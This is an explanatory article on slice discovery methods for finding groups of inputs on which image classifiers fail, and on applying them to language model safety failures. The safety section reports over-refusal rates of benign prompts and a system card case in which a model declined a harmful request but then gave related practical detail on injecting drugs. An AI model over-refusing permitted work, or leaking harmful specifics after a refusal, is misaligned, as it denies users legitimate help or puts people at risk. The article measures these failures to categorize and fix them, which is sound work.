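# Slice discovery in computer vision and what it teaches about categorizing language model safety failures

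## What a slice is, and why safety researchers look to image classifiers

Slice discovery is the search for groups of inputs that share something a person can recognize and on which a machine learning model fails unusually often. Researchers developed it mainly for image classifiers, programs that assign a label to a picture. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), a paper on one of the best-known methods, introduces the problem with a medical case. Classifiers for detecting a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) in chest X-rays relied partly on whether the picture showed a chest drain. Doctors insert this tube to treat a collapsed lung, so anyone who has one already has a diagnosis. The classifiers often missed collapsed lungs in patients who had no drain, the patients a hospital most needs to find.

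*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) measured the problem in a public collection of 112,120 X-rays. A radiologist reviewed an existing neural network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then marked whether a drain was visible for each collapsed lung in the test set. The team scored the network by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure mostly reflected patients already being treated, because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. Those cases are usually benign, but an untreated collapsed lung can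 be fatal.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data that contain important subgroups no label records. The X-ray collection had a label for collapsed lungs but not for drains, so nobody could have computed the 0.77 without first suspecting that drains mattered.

One remedy is to list in advance every subgroup that might matter and label the test data accordingly. This exposed a weakness in a hip-fracture detector, which caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those a radiologist had marked as subtle. But whoever writes the list has to think of the right subgroups. Another option is to read through the errors, which is how the drains were found, but a reader can easily overlook a rare subgroup. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes slicing by recorded attributes as still the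 standard approach in medicine, but this cannot reveal a subgroup that the records leave out.

Poor performance on an unrecorded group can also look like a difference between other groups. Earlier studies found that collapsed-lung classifiers performed differently on men and women, but could not explain why. In *Slicing Through Bias*, Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024) used a test set in which the same share of men and women had chest drains, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

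### The formal problem

A slice is a set of examples that share an attribute. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of photos of vintage cars in a large image collection, and lists "subgroup" and "stratum" among the synonyms. An error slice is a slice on which the model does clearly worse than on the data as a whole. A slice discovery method is an algorithm that takes a model and labeled data and returns candidate error slices, without anyone specifying which attributes to look for.

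Eyuboglu and colleagues state the problem with variables $(X, Y, S)$. $X$ is the input, $Y$ is its correct label, and $S$ is a list of $k$ zeros and ones that records which slices the example belongs to. Slices may overlap. In the X-ray case, $S^{(1)}$ could mark healthy lungs with a drain and $S^{(2)}$ collapsed lungs without one. Let $h$ be the model and $\ell$ a score such as accuracy, where higher is better. The model underperforms on slice $j$ if

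$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=1] \;<\; \mathbb{E}[\ell(h(X),Y)\mid S^{(j)}=0]-\epsilon$$

The average score inside the slice must be lower than the average outside it by more than a margin $\epsilon$, which depends on the application. Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 10 points of accuracy in their experiments.

The method receives the model and a set of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$. It does not receive $S$, and that is the whole difficulty. What it returns is a set of slicing functions $\psi$, each of which takes an example with its label and outputs 1 (in the group) or 0 (out of it). The output counts as a success if every true slice $u$ has some slicing function $v$ for which

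$$P(S^{(u)}=1\mid \psi^{(v)}(X,Y)=1) > \beta$$

where $\beta$ is a threshold. This is a condition on purity only. A function that picks out ten members of a thousand-member slice, and nothing else, passes.

The traditional definition of a slice, as *GH-ESD* (2025) gives it, compares the model's performance on the slice with its overall average, while Eyuboglu and colleagues compare it with performance on everything outside the slice. The two comparisons give nearly the same result for small slices, but when a slice makes up half the data, a gap of 10 points against the rest is only 5 points against the average. Both definitions treat each example as either in the slice or out of it. *GH-ESD* drops this yes-or-no membership because it is sensitive to noise and to fluctuations in error rates. It instead scores how strongly each example fits a proposed description, and defines an error slice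 as a description for which the model's error rises consistently with that score.

The inequality captures underperformance. The other requirement is coherence, the degree to which the members of a slice share one thing a person can recognize. Coherence has no formula here; Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each true slice matches a concept familiar to an expert in the field. A method needs both requirements. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* that a random sample of misclassified images has a very high error rate but may not fit any description. Nobody can act on such a group. Images of collapsed lungs with a drain form a very coherent group, but the network does better on them than on average.

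Plumb and colleagues also warn that an error slice is defined by the classifier's error rate on every example with an attribute, including those a discovery method leaves out. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of the pictures of zebras with people right. A method that returned only the other 10% would have found a coherent set of pictures, all of them errors, and a reader could easily conclude that the classifier always fails on zebras with people.

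### How the methods work

X-rays don't come with a label saying whether a drain is present, so slice discovery methods begin by turning each image into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that similar images lie close together. Olesen and colleagues describe the usual next steps as optionally shortening the list, grouping nearby images into clusters, and ranking the clusters by how badly the model does on them. Some methods then describe each cluster in words.

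Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had already tried a simple version of this. They took the network's internal numbers for each test image, recorded just before its final output, and split the images of each class into two to five clusters with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each point to its nearest cluster center and updates the centers until they stop moving. Then they compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Among the images of collapsed lungs, drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a person comparing the two would have had a good chance of noticing the difference. The same procedure separated very little in a collection of bone X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other.

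Later methods refine each step.

- **Embed.** Most use the classifier's own internal representation, as the k-means experiment did. This has a drawback, which *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* calls a paradox: training pushes a network to ignore variation that is irrelevant to the label, and that may be the variation a slice discovery method needs. Domino uses CLIP, a separate model that places images and text in one space (a cross-modal embedding).
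- **Reduce.** Clustering is generally easier with fewer numbers per image. PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, goes down to two, while Domino keeps 128.
- **Cluster.** The most common tool is a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the data as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates how likely each image is to belong to each cloud. PlaneSpot feeds the classifier's confidence in the correct class into the clustering too, so that images end up together when they look alike and the classifier does about equally well on them.
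- **Rank.** PlaneSpot multiplies a cluster's error rate by the number of errors in it. A cluster of 50 images with 20 errors scores 8, slightly less than a cluster of 10 images with 9 errors, at 8.1.
- **Describe.** Many early methods stopped after ranking and left users to look through the images and work out what they had in common. Domino finds the text that lies nearest to the cluster in the shared space.

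A description of what the images have in common may not explain why the classifier fails on them. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that the description usually comes from a second model unconnected to the classifier under study. Their method instead groups errors by the concepts that the classifier itself got wrong, such as "dark skin" in a picture of a skin lesion, but it only works on classifiers built to predict such concepts as a step toward their answer.

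### Rules over columns

Slicing is older and simpler for tabular data. Chung, Kraska and colleagues (2018), in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation*, built Slice Finder, which defines a slice as one or more conditions on columns joined by "and", such as "country is Germany and gender is male". Their running example is a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Its log loss, which penalizes confidence in wrong answers, is 0.35 over all 30,000 people, 0.41 for men, 0.22 for women and 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with a doctorate. The doctorate slice needs no interpretation because the rule that defines it also describes it. Chung and colleagues used clustering only as a baseline, because the members of a cluster can differ on so many columns that nobody can summarize them.

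A search through thousands of rules will turn up some bad-looking slices by luck. Even with eight tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%. Slice Finder therefore requires the gap in loss to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests, and large relative to the spread of losses within the groups. Among the slices that pass, it gives priority to those with fewer conditions and more members.

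Slice Finder can miss the worst slices, because it stops once it has found as many as the user asked for. Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, gave an exact search. They score a slice $S$ by

$$\text{score}(S)=\alpha\left(\frac{\bar e_S}{\bar e}-1\right)-(1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|}-1\right)$$

where $\bar e_S$ is the average error in the slice, $\bar e$ the average error overall, $n$ the number of examples and $|S|$ the number in the slice. The first term rewards a high error rate, the second penalizes small size, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. With $\alpha$ at 0.9, a slice that holds a tenth of the data at three times the average error scores 0.9. A slice with the same error rate and a fiftieth of the data scores −3.1, and SliceLine discards it. The search is feasible because adding a condition to a rule can only shrink the slice and its total error, which lets the algorithm rule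 out whole families of longer rules without checking them.

This branch is still in use, including on text. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) applies SliceLine to language model errors. On LongBench v2, a test of reading long documents, one rule with three conditions picked out questions with a 93% error rate. The paper treats such rules as candidates that still need confirmation. The rules can also only use properties of a question that someone chose to record beforehand.

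### The same task for language models

Safety testing of language models produces large numbers of failures, which then have to be categorized. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one language model wrote test prompts, a second replied, and a classifier flagged tens of thousands of the replies as offensive. The kinds of failure the researchers identified included discriminatory jokes repeated from the training data and insults aimed at the user.

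In the terms used above, the prompt is the input $X$ and the reply takes the place of the predicted label. There is usually no known correct reply to compare it with, so a judge, which may be a person or another model, reads each reply and decides whether it is safe. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, have their judges sort replies into refusals, safe compliance and unsafe compliance, and define two error rates:

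$$\text{over-refusal}=P(\text{refusal}\mid\text{benign prompt})$$

$$\text{harmful compliance}=P(\text{unsafe reply}\mid\text{harmful prompt})$$

Across the 21 models tested, the two rates had almost no correlation (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the benign prompts in one test set and still gave unsafe replies to 11.7% of the harmful ones. Researchers looking for groups of failures therefore have to specify which error they are studying.

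Language models have error slices too. On ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6% of the benign prompts overall and 16.3% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Al Hasan and Biswas could compute the rate for this slice because each prompt is labeled with the group it mentions. Most prompt attributes that might matter have no such label.

Anthropic publishes both error rates for its Claude models, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows why developers want categories. On harmful requests across 16 policy areas and seven languages, the model gave a harmless reply 94.67% of the time, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. Developers can't fix a 1.67-point drop from the total alone, so the breakdown by policy area is more useful. Most of the drop came from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered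 eating and targeted violence. In the failing replies, the model tended to refuse the explicit request and then give closely related practical detail. In one case it declined to name a dose for injection but then gave specifics on how to inject more safely.

A developer who knows this can write training examples or instructions for that situation. General instructions can also cause over-refusal. With the system prompt of Anthropic's consumer app, the harmless rate rose to 99.53%, but the refusal rate for benign prompts rose from 0% to 0.34%. The best way to group failures also depends on how the developer plans to fix them. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (2026), which covers language-model errors in general and not safety, sorts them by the skill the model failed to show, which suits someone planning what to train next.

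Categories also matter when deciding whether to deploy a model at all. In an example from Stanford AI Lab, a children's hospital should probably not use a diagnostic model that does worse on younger patients. The hospital would use the model on patients it hasn't been tested on, so the category has to describe the model's failures on them as well as the failures already recorded.

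## How Domino finds a failing group of images and names it

Domino embeds a set of images, groups them into slices by appearance and type of error, then picks a caption for each slice from a list of phrases. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues demonstrate it in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino* on a widely used image classifier that they turned into a car detector. The detector made 155 mistakes on 50,000 photos. Scrolling through them was slow and showed no clear trend, and some were labeling errors. Domino returned slices of car interiors, cars driving off-road, vintage trucks, racecars and police vehicles, and one slice whose images seemed to have nothing in common.

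### Embedding the images

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, that output lists of numbers, called embeddings, of the same length. Its developers trained them together on 400 million captioned pictures so that each picture lies closer to its own caption than to other pictures' captions. Two photos of car interiors tend to lie near each other even if the colors and angles differ, because people would describe them in similar words. Domino depends on this because embeddings shaped by what people write about pictures should be a good place to look for coherent slices.

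CLIP's training pictures came from the web, so it is likely to represent X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained similar models, one on 89,651 chest X-rays with radiologists' reports and one on 6,254 recordings of brain activity with neurologists' reports. Domino can search images that have no captions, but training the embedding requires a large collection of similar images that do.

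### Grouping by appearance and error

Domino builds the labels and predictions into its clustering model, alongside the embeddings. Clustering the embeddings alone would group similar-looking cars whether or not the detector failed on them. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that adding the classifier's loss to each embedding as one more number often missed the failing slices, probably because the other numbers outweighed the loss.

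The model assumes that each image comes from one of $\bar k$ slices. Every slice $j$ has three parts:

- a Gaussian (a bell-shaped cloud) over embeddings, with a center and a spread;
- a distribution over true labels, such as 90% "car" and 10% "not a car";
- a distribution over the classifier's predictions.

Let $z_i$ be the embedding of image $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. For slice $j$, let $\pi_j$ be its share of all images, $N_j(z_i)$ the density of its Gaussian at $z_i$, and $p_j(y_i)$ and $q_j(\hat y_i)$ the shares of its members with that label and that prediction. Domino looks for the slices that maximize the log-likelihood

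$$\log L=\sum_i \log\Big(\sum_j \pi_j\,N_j(z_i)\,\big[p_j(y_i)\,q_j(\hat y_i)\big]^{\gamma}\Big)$$

The product inside the inner sum is large when slice $j$ is common, the image lies near the slice's center, and the image's label and prediction are typical of the slice.

The fitting procedure, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each image belongs to each slice, and the second uses those probabilities to recompute every slice's center, spread and frequencies. Neither step can lower the likelihood, so the procedure repeats them until the values stabilize, though the final solution may be better than nearby ones without being the best overall.

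Because of that last risk, the starting point matters. Starting from ordinary k-means clusters gave slices that mixed, for example, false positives with true positives, so Domino starts each slice with images from a single cell of the confusion matrix, the table of true labels against predictions. For a yes-or-no task, the table has four cells: true positives, true negatives, false positives and false negatives. Eyuboglu and colleagues fit 25 slices, so at least six begin in each cell.

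### What the exponent γ does

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much the label and prediction count relative to the embedding. Take a photo of a car that the detector missed, so its true label is 1 and its prediction is 0. It could belong to either of two slices:

- In slice A, 90% of the members are cars and the detector predicts "not a car" for 10%. These are mostly cars that it recognizes.
- In slice B, 90% are cars and the detector predicts "not a car" for 80%. These are mostly cars that it misses.

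The label and prediction terms multiply to $0.9\times0.1=0.09$ for A and $0.9\times0.8=0.72$ for B. The product is 8 times larger for B, or $8^\gamma$ times larger once the exponent is applied. Suppose the slices are equally common, but the photo looks much more like the members of A, so the embedding term is 100 times larger for A. At $\gamma=1$, the odds are 100 to 8 for A, and B gets about 7% of the membership. At $\gamma=10$, the factor of 8 becomes about a billion, and B gets nearly all of the membership. A and B get equal membership when $\gamma$ is about 2.2.

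The parameter $\gamma$ balances grouping images by the detector's errors against grouping them by appearance. A high value groups the missed cars together even if they look different, while a low value groups images that look alike, though the detector may do well on them.

Eyuboglu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10 in their experiments. Such a large value makes sense because an embedding of 128 numbers can produce ratios much larger than 100 to 1. Suppose slices A and B have the same spread, and a photo sits at the center of A and half a standard deviation from the center of B on each of the 128 numbers. Its embedding is then about 9 million times as likely under A as under B. A factor of 8 in favor of B would leave the photo in A, but a factor of a billion would move it to B.

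No formula gives the right value of $\gamma$. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise users to lower it when the slices seem incoherent and raise it when the classifier does well on them, so a person's judgment of coherence affects what Domino finds. The software has separate weights for labels and predictions. In the demonstrations, Eyuboglu and colleagues set both to 40 for the car detector and 20 for a necktie detector. A high setting pulls more errors into a slice, so the error rate inside the slice could be much higher than the group-wide failure rate, which is how often the detector fails on all photos of car interiors.

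After fitting, Domino ranks the slices by how much their predictions differ from their labels. It takes each category's share of the predictions, subtracts its share of the labels, and adds up the absolute differences. Slice A scores 0, because cars make up 90% of both its labels and its predictions. Slice B scores $|0.2-0.9|+|0.8-0.1|=1.4$ out of a possible 2. The score misses errors that cancel out, so a slice with 50 false alarms and 50 misses would get 0 even though every prediction in it is wrong. Domino starts each slice from one cell of the confusion matrix, which makes such mixtures less likely.

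The model also assumes that every image belongs to a single slice. Real error slices can overlap, and an image of a police car taken from the inside would have to split its membership between two of them.

### Choosing a caption

To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members, weighting each by its degree of membership. It subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class and compares the difference with the embedding of every phrase in its list. The winning phrase is

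$$\arg\max_{t}\; z_t^{\text{text}}\cdot(\bar z_{\text{slice}}-\bar z_{\text{class}})$$

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.

A toy example shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, one for how much a picture looks like a car and one for how much it shows an interior. Let the slice average be (0.8, 0.3), the average for all cars (0.8, 0.1), the phrase "a car" (1, 0) and the phrase "the inside of a car" (0.6, 0.8). Without the subtraction, "a car" scores 0.80 and "the inside of a car" scores 0.72, so the slice would be named "a car", which doesn't help the user because it fits every image in the class. Subtracting the average for all cars from the slice average leaves (0, 0.2), so "a car" scores 0 and "the inside of a car" scores 0.16.

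The list of phrases comes from outside the data. For celebrity portraits, Eyuboglu and colleagues wrote about thirty templates such as "a photo of a ___ woman", had a language model fill the blanks in 100,000 ways, and kept the 10,000 phrases the model rated most plausible. For everyday photos, they filled a single template, "a photo of ___", with the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. The medical lists consisted of text from doctors' reports, and the list for X-rays had nearly 160,000 entries.

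Domino can only choose captions from the list. If the template has one blank, filled by one word, Domino might describe a slice of blond men as "a photo of blond" or "a photo of men", but it can't combine the two. The formula always returns the highest-scoring phrase, even if every phrase fits badly, so the incoherent slice from the car detector gets a caption too. A user has to look at the images to tell whether a caption is good or just the least bad one. *PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2024) identifies poor descriptions and incoherent groups as the two common weaknesses of methods that find clusters first and describe them afterwards.

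The list can also bias comparisons between methods. When Konforti and colleagues tested Domino against their own CB-SLICE, they built Domino's phrases from the concepts that CB-SLICE uses. This gave both methods the same vocabulary, but the test did not measure how Domino's captions would compare if it had a broader list.

### Domino and its predecessors

Four earlier methods also search for error slices in embeddings. *Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) and *No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GEORGE, find slices mainly as a step toward repairing classifiers. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) introduced Barlow, and *The Spotlight* (d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method that most directly inspired Domino's grouping step.

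| Method | Embedding | How it groups images | Needs the classifier's internals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiaccuracy | A separate network that compresses and reconstructs images | A linear formula predicts how wrong the classifier is | No |
| GEORGE | The classifier's own last hidden layer | Clusters within each class | Yes |
| Barlow | A separate network trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to images | A short decision tree predicts failure | No |
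| Spotlight | The classifier's own last hidden layer | A search for one compact region with high average loss | Yes |
| Domino | CLIP or a similar cross-modal model | A mixture model over embeddings, labels and predictions | No |

Spotlight gives image $i$, with embedding $x_i$, the weight $k_i=\max(1-\tau\lVert x_i-\mu\rVert^2,\,0)$. The weight is 1 at the center $\mu$ and falls to zero with distance, faster when $\tau$ is larger. Spotlight then moves and resizes the region of positive weight to maximize the weighted average loss. The weights must add up to at least a minimum total, or the region would shrink onto the single worst image. For image datasets, d'Eon and colleagues set this minimum at 2% of the dataset size. To find another region, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

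Loss measures how wrong a prediction is but not in which direction, so a spotlight can mix false alarms with misses. Domino tends to separate them because it treats labels and predictions as two variables. However, a spotlight can include images from several classes. In a large photo collection, one spotlight covered pictures of green plants, often with an animal hiding among them. GEORGE could not have returned that group because it divides each class separately.

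Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones, and that these were often the rare subclasses on which the classifier did badly. GEORGE therefore divides each class into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones. It then retrains the classifier to do well on its worst cluster. Across four image tasks, this cut the error rate on the worst true subclass by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for retraining with the correct subclass labels.

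Multiaccuracy, a method from Kim and colleagues, fits a linear formula to the embeddings instead of forming clusters. For each image, the formula predicts one divided by the probability that the classifier gave to the correct answer. That value is 10 if the correct answer got 10%, and 2 if it got 50%. The method uses the formula to adjust the classifier's predictions, then fits a new formula to the errors that remain. With a classifier that labels faces as male or female, the highest-scoring photos were of women in the first round and of dark-skinned women in the second. Users get no explanation beyond the images and their scores.

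Barlow describes failing groups with rules. For each class, it picks the 20 features that carry the most information about failure and builds a tree with at most three levels of yes-or-no splits. In one case, a classifier missed 31% of all pictures of purses but 42% of those with a low value on feature 1456. To find out what a feature responds to, people look at the six images with the highest values, at heatmaps of the relevant regions, and at versions of the images that exaggerate the feature. In this case, they identified the buckle. The 42% covers every purse below the cutoff, including those the classifier got right, so it is closer to a group-wide failure rate than the error rate of a Domino slice is. But the group is still defined by a numerical cutoff, and "purses without a buckle" is a person's interpretation of it.

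### Which embedding to use

GEORGE and Spotlight use the numbers in the classifier's own last layer. Sohoni and colleagues argue that because the classifier computes its answer from these numbers, it would be equally accurate on two subclasses if their numbers had exactly the same distribution. Any gap in accuracy must therefore show up in the numbers. This partly answers the worry that training erases the variation a slice discovery method needs, because training can't erase the variation that causes the errors.

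But a difference can be hard to find even when it exists. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) point out that a network may, for instance, memorize its few training photos of older women and then give very different embeddings to new photos of older women. They use CLIP embeddings instead, and found that their method worked less well on the classifier's embeddings.

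Kim and colleagues compared embeddings directly. Their face classifier misclassified 39.8% of the dark-skinned women in one test set. Correction reduced this error rate to 12.5% with the separate network's embedding, 13.6% with the classifier's last layer and 17.0% with the layer before it. The test set had only about 88 dark-skinned women, so the first two results differ by one person. In the experiments with planted slices, which are stronger evidence, CLIP did clearly better than the classifier's own layer on most kinds of slice.

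The choice also determines who can use a method. Domino needs only the images, the correct labels and the classifier's predictions, so it works on a commercial model that outsiders can reach only through an online service. GEORGE and Spotlight need the network's internal activations, which those outsiders can't see.

### Other ways to name a failure

Jain and colleagues look for a direction in CLIP's space instead of a cluster. For each class, they fit a linear boundary between the images the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The direction perpendicular to the boundary runs from easy images to hard ones. In one task, the classifier had to tell old faces from young ones, and they had chosen training photos in which most of the old people were men. The direction for the class "old" ran from men to women.

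"Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space" captions the direction that separates a model's errors from its successes. It starts with a generic phrase for the class, such as "a photo of a person", and tests more specific ones, such as "a photo of a person with a moustache". It subtracts the generic phrase's embedding from the specific one's, rescales the result to length 1, and measures how closely it aligns with the direction. Domino's caption instead describes what is unusual about a slice compared with its class. Suppose a detector misses vintage trucks, and most photos of those trucks also show grass. Domino's average would reflect the grass as well as the truck. If the detector handles other cars on grass without trouble, the direction separating errors from successes would give grass little weight.

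Jain and colleagues tested the captions on 20 groups of image classes, each with one deliberately rare subclass, such as beavers among aquatic mammals. The caption for the rare subclass ranked first in 80% of the groups. But each list had only five captions, one per subclass, so it always included the right answer, and guessing would have scored 20%. The method also finds only one direction per class, so a class with two separate problems gets a single caption.

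Jain and colleagues' method does offer two checks that Domino lacks. First, if the boundary can't predict errors on images held back from the fitting, the class probably has no simple failure pattern to name. Second, they ranked all the cat images by closeness to a caption such as "a photo of a white cat on grass" and measured the classifier's accuracy on the nearest ones. This tests the caption on images that the method did not select for being misclassified, although it relies on CLIP to determine which images fit. They could also avoid the list of captions by feeding the direction to an image generator, which produced white cats on grass.

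*Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language* (Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues, 2023) introduces DrML, a method that names groups before testing them. The user lists attributes, such as bird species and places. DrML combines these into sentences and feeds the sentences' embeddings to the image classifier in place of pictures. If the classifier does poorly on a combination, that combination is an error slice that already has a description. The method requires a classifier built on CLIP embeddings, because only such a classifier accepts text.

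CLIP keeps images and captions in two separate regions of its space, so it is not obvious that the substitution should work. Zhang and colleagues found that the offset between the regions is nearly constant and lies at right angles to the variation that matters, so a classifier can mostly ignore it. Subtracting each region's average removes the offset, and this raised the agreement between predictions from images and predictions from their captions from 96.4% to 98.4%. Domino's captioning step subtracts one average of images from another, so a constant offset cancels there too.

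DrML predicted from text alone that a bird classifier would get 33% of photos of waterbirds on land right, and the actual figure was 32%. It can also test combinations that no available photo shows, while Domino can only find slices that are present in its data. But DrML can raise false alarms. For a classifier of colored shapes, it predicted 50% accuracy on pink triangles, a combination absent from the training data. Zhang and colleagues count this among their correct discoveries, yet the classifier got 98.6% of the pink triangle images right. The fixed list is also a problem at an earlier stage, because DrML tests only attributes that the user thought of. In *GH-ESD*, a language model helps by proposing possible failures, which the method then checks against the errors.

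### When the inputs are already text

Domino's grouping step needs an embedding, a correct label and the model's prediction for each example. For a language model's safety failures, an ordinary text embedding of the prompt could replace CLIP. The label could be whether the prompt is harmful or benign, and the prediction could be whether the model complied or refused, as decided by a judge. Harmful compliance and over-refusal would then be different cells of the confusion matrix, so Domino would start with them in separate groups. However, this scheme would count a safe and helpful reply to a harmful prompt as compliance, and therefore as an error.

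*CASPER* (2026) describes EDisa, a version of the mixture model for text classifiers. EDisa replaces Domino's separate label and prediction categories with two continuous numbers: the distance between the prediction and the correct label, and the classifier's confidence. It handles only classification tasks and encoder-only models, which turn text into embeddings and don't write replies, so it can't analyze a chatbot's answers directly.

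The captioning step changes more. Inputs and captions are now both text, so a cross-modal embedding isn't necessary. But CLIP was trained to place descriptions near the images they describe, whereas a general text embedding places texts near others with a similar meaning. The phrase "reviews written in Spanish" is in English and isn't a review, so a general text embedding may not place it near the reviews it describes.

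d'Eon and colleagues met this example when they ran Spotlight on 20,000 Amazon reviews and a model that classifies them as positive or negative. Reading the top reviews in each spotlight did not reveal much, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent there. One spotlight turned out to consist of Spanish reviews, which the model, trained only on English, consistently called negative. Another held long-winded reviews of novels. The authors describe their results on a second text task, answering questions about a passage, as more ambiguous. Word counts work well for a language or a topic. Prompts that share a tactic, such as asking for something harmful as part of a story, may have few words in common.

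## Competing definitions of a coherent slice

Whether prompts that share a tactic belong in one slice depends on the definition of coherence. Researchers broadly agree that members of a slice should share a recognizable feature, but an algorithm needs a definition it can compute. Domino groups examples that are close together in CLIP's embedding space and have similar labels and predictions. According to *GH-ESD*, most methods treat slices either as regions of an embedding or as combinations of attributes listed in advance. Slices defined in either way need not match what a person would call one kind of failure, and methods with different definitions can divide the same errors differently. Most of the evidence on these definitions comes from images.

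### Closeness on a two-dimensional map

PlaneSpot, the method of Plumb and colleagues, groups images that lie close together on a two-dimensional map. For each image in a given class, it takes the activations from the classifier's last hidden layer and compresses them to two coordinates with scvis, a program first used to identify cell types. Plumb and colleagues chose scvis because identifying cell types and discovering slices both involve finding small groups in data with many dimensions.

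PlaneSpot rescales the two coordinates to run from 0 to 1 and adds the classifier's confidence in the correct class, multiplied by a weight $w$. Image $i$ becomes

$$r_i=(s_{i1},\;s_{i2},\;w\,h_i)$$

where $s_{i1}$ and $s_{i2}$ are its map coordinates and $h_i$ is the confidence. A Gaussian mixture model clusters these triples. It chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a good fit and penalizes extra clusters.

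Plumb and colleagues set $w$ to 0.025, so complete confidence and no confidence differ by only 2.5% of the map's width. They tuned the method on 20 image classifiers with planted slices, which are error slices that experimenters create on purpose. PlaneSpot's discovery rate, the share of planted slices it found, was 0.57 without confidence, 0.95 with $w=0.025$, and 0.87 with $w=0.1$.

Reducing each image to so few numbers also helped. On 50 other classifiers, the discovery rate was 0.85 with two map dimensions and 0.86 with four, but 0.66 with eight and 0.53 with sixteen. The kind of map mattered too, since principal component analysis, which mainly preserves straight-line distances, reached only 0.70 with two dimensions.

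However, a map can show clusters that are barely present in the data. Part of scvis comes from t-SNE, a popular technique for drawing such maps. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that data with almost no separation between groups can produce the same t-SNE map as data with well-separated groups. The reason is that t-SNE converts the distance $d_{ij}$ between points $i$ and $j$ into a relative closeness:

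$$p_{j\mid i}=\frac{\exp(-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

Adding the same constant to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor, which cancels. Suppose squared distances are 1 within groups and 9 between them, so points in different groups are three times as far apart. Adding 100 makes the squared distances 101 and 109, so the distances differ by only 4%, but the map is the same.

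Bergam and colleagues also proved that t-SNE can't show one point as extremely far from all the others, and in their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside clusters. That could hide small error slices, which Plumb and colleagues found can appear as a few outliers. The proofs don't apply directly to PlaneSpot, because it uses scvis, which combines t-SNE with a second objective. But *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025) advises against clustering on any two-dimensional map, because the clusters can reflect distortions in the map. PlaneSpot did better with two dimensions than with sixteen, which suggests that the distortion can be worth accepting, at least for planted slices.

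The clustering step can also fail when the map is good. On average, 57% of the images in a slice that PlaneSpot missed were in clusters that merged several true slices. Plumb and colleagues inspected the maps for ten of the worst cases and could easily see the separate slices in eight.

A single concept can also occupy several places on the map. One known error slice for a necktie classifier is ties without people. Pictures of cats wearing ties belong to this slice but lie apart from the rest of it, so a method based on closeness would probably return them separately. A person could easily see that both groups fit the description "ties without people".

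### Errors with the same cause

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) requires the errors in a slice to be "wrong for the same reason". Its example is a hip-fracture detector that is moved to a new hospital. The detector might fail on some X-rays because it had learned to rely on a pattern left by the old hospital's scanner, and on others because the patients are unlike those it was trained on. Under this definition, the two kinds of error belong in separate slices even if the X-rays look alike.

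Their method, InfEmbed, looks for causes in the training data. It asks how much the loss on a test image would change if developers removed one training image and retrained the classifier. Retraining once for every training image would take far too long, so InfEmbed estimates the answer with an influence function:

$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $z'$ is the training image and $z$ is the test image. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ lists how the loss on $z$ responds to a small change in each of the classifier's parameters. Adjusting the parameters to fit the training image improves the answer on the test image if the two gradients point in similar directions, and worsens it if they point in opposite directions. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the total training loss, and its inverse gives more weight to parameter changes that barely affect the rest of the training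 data.

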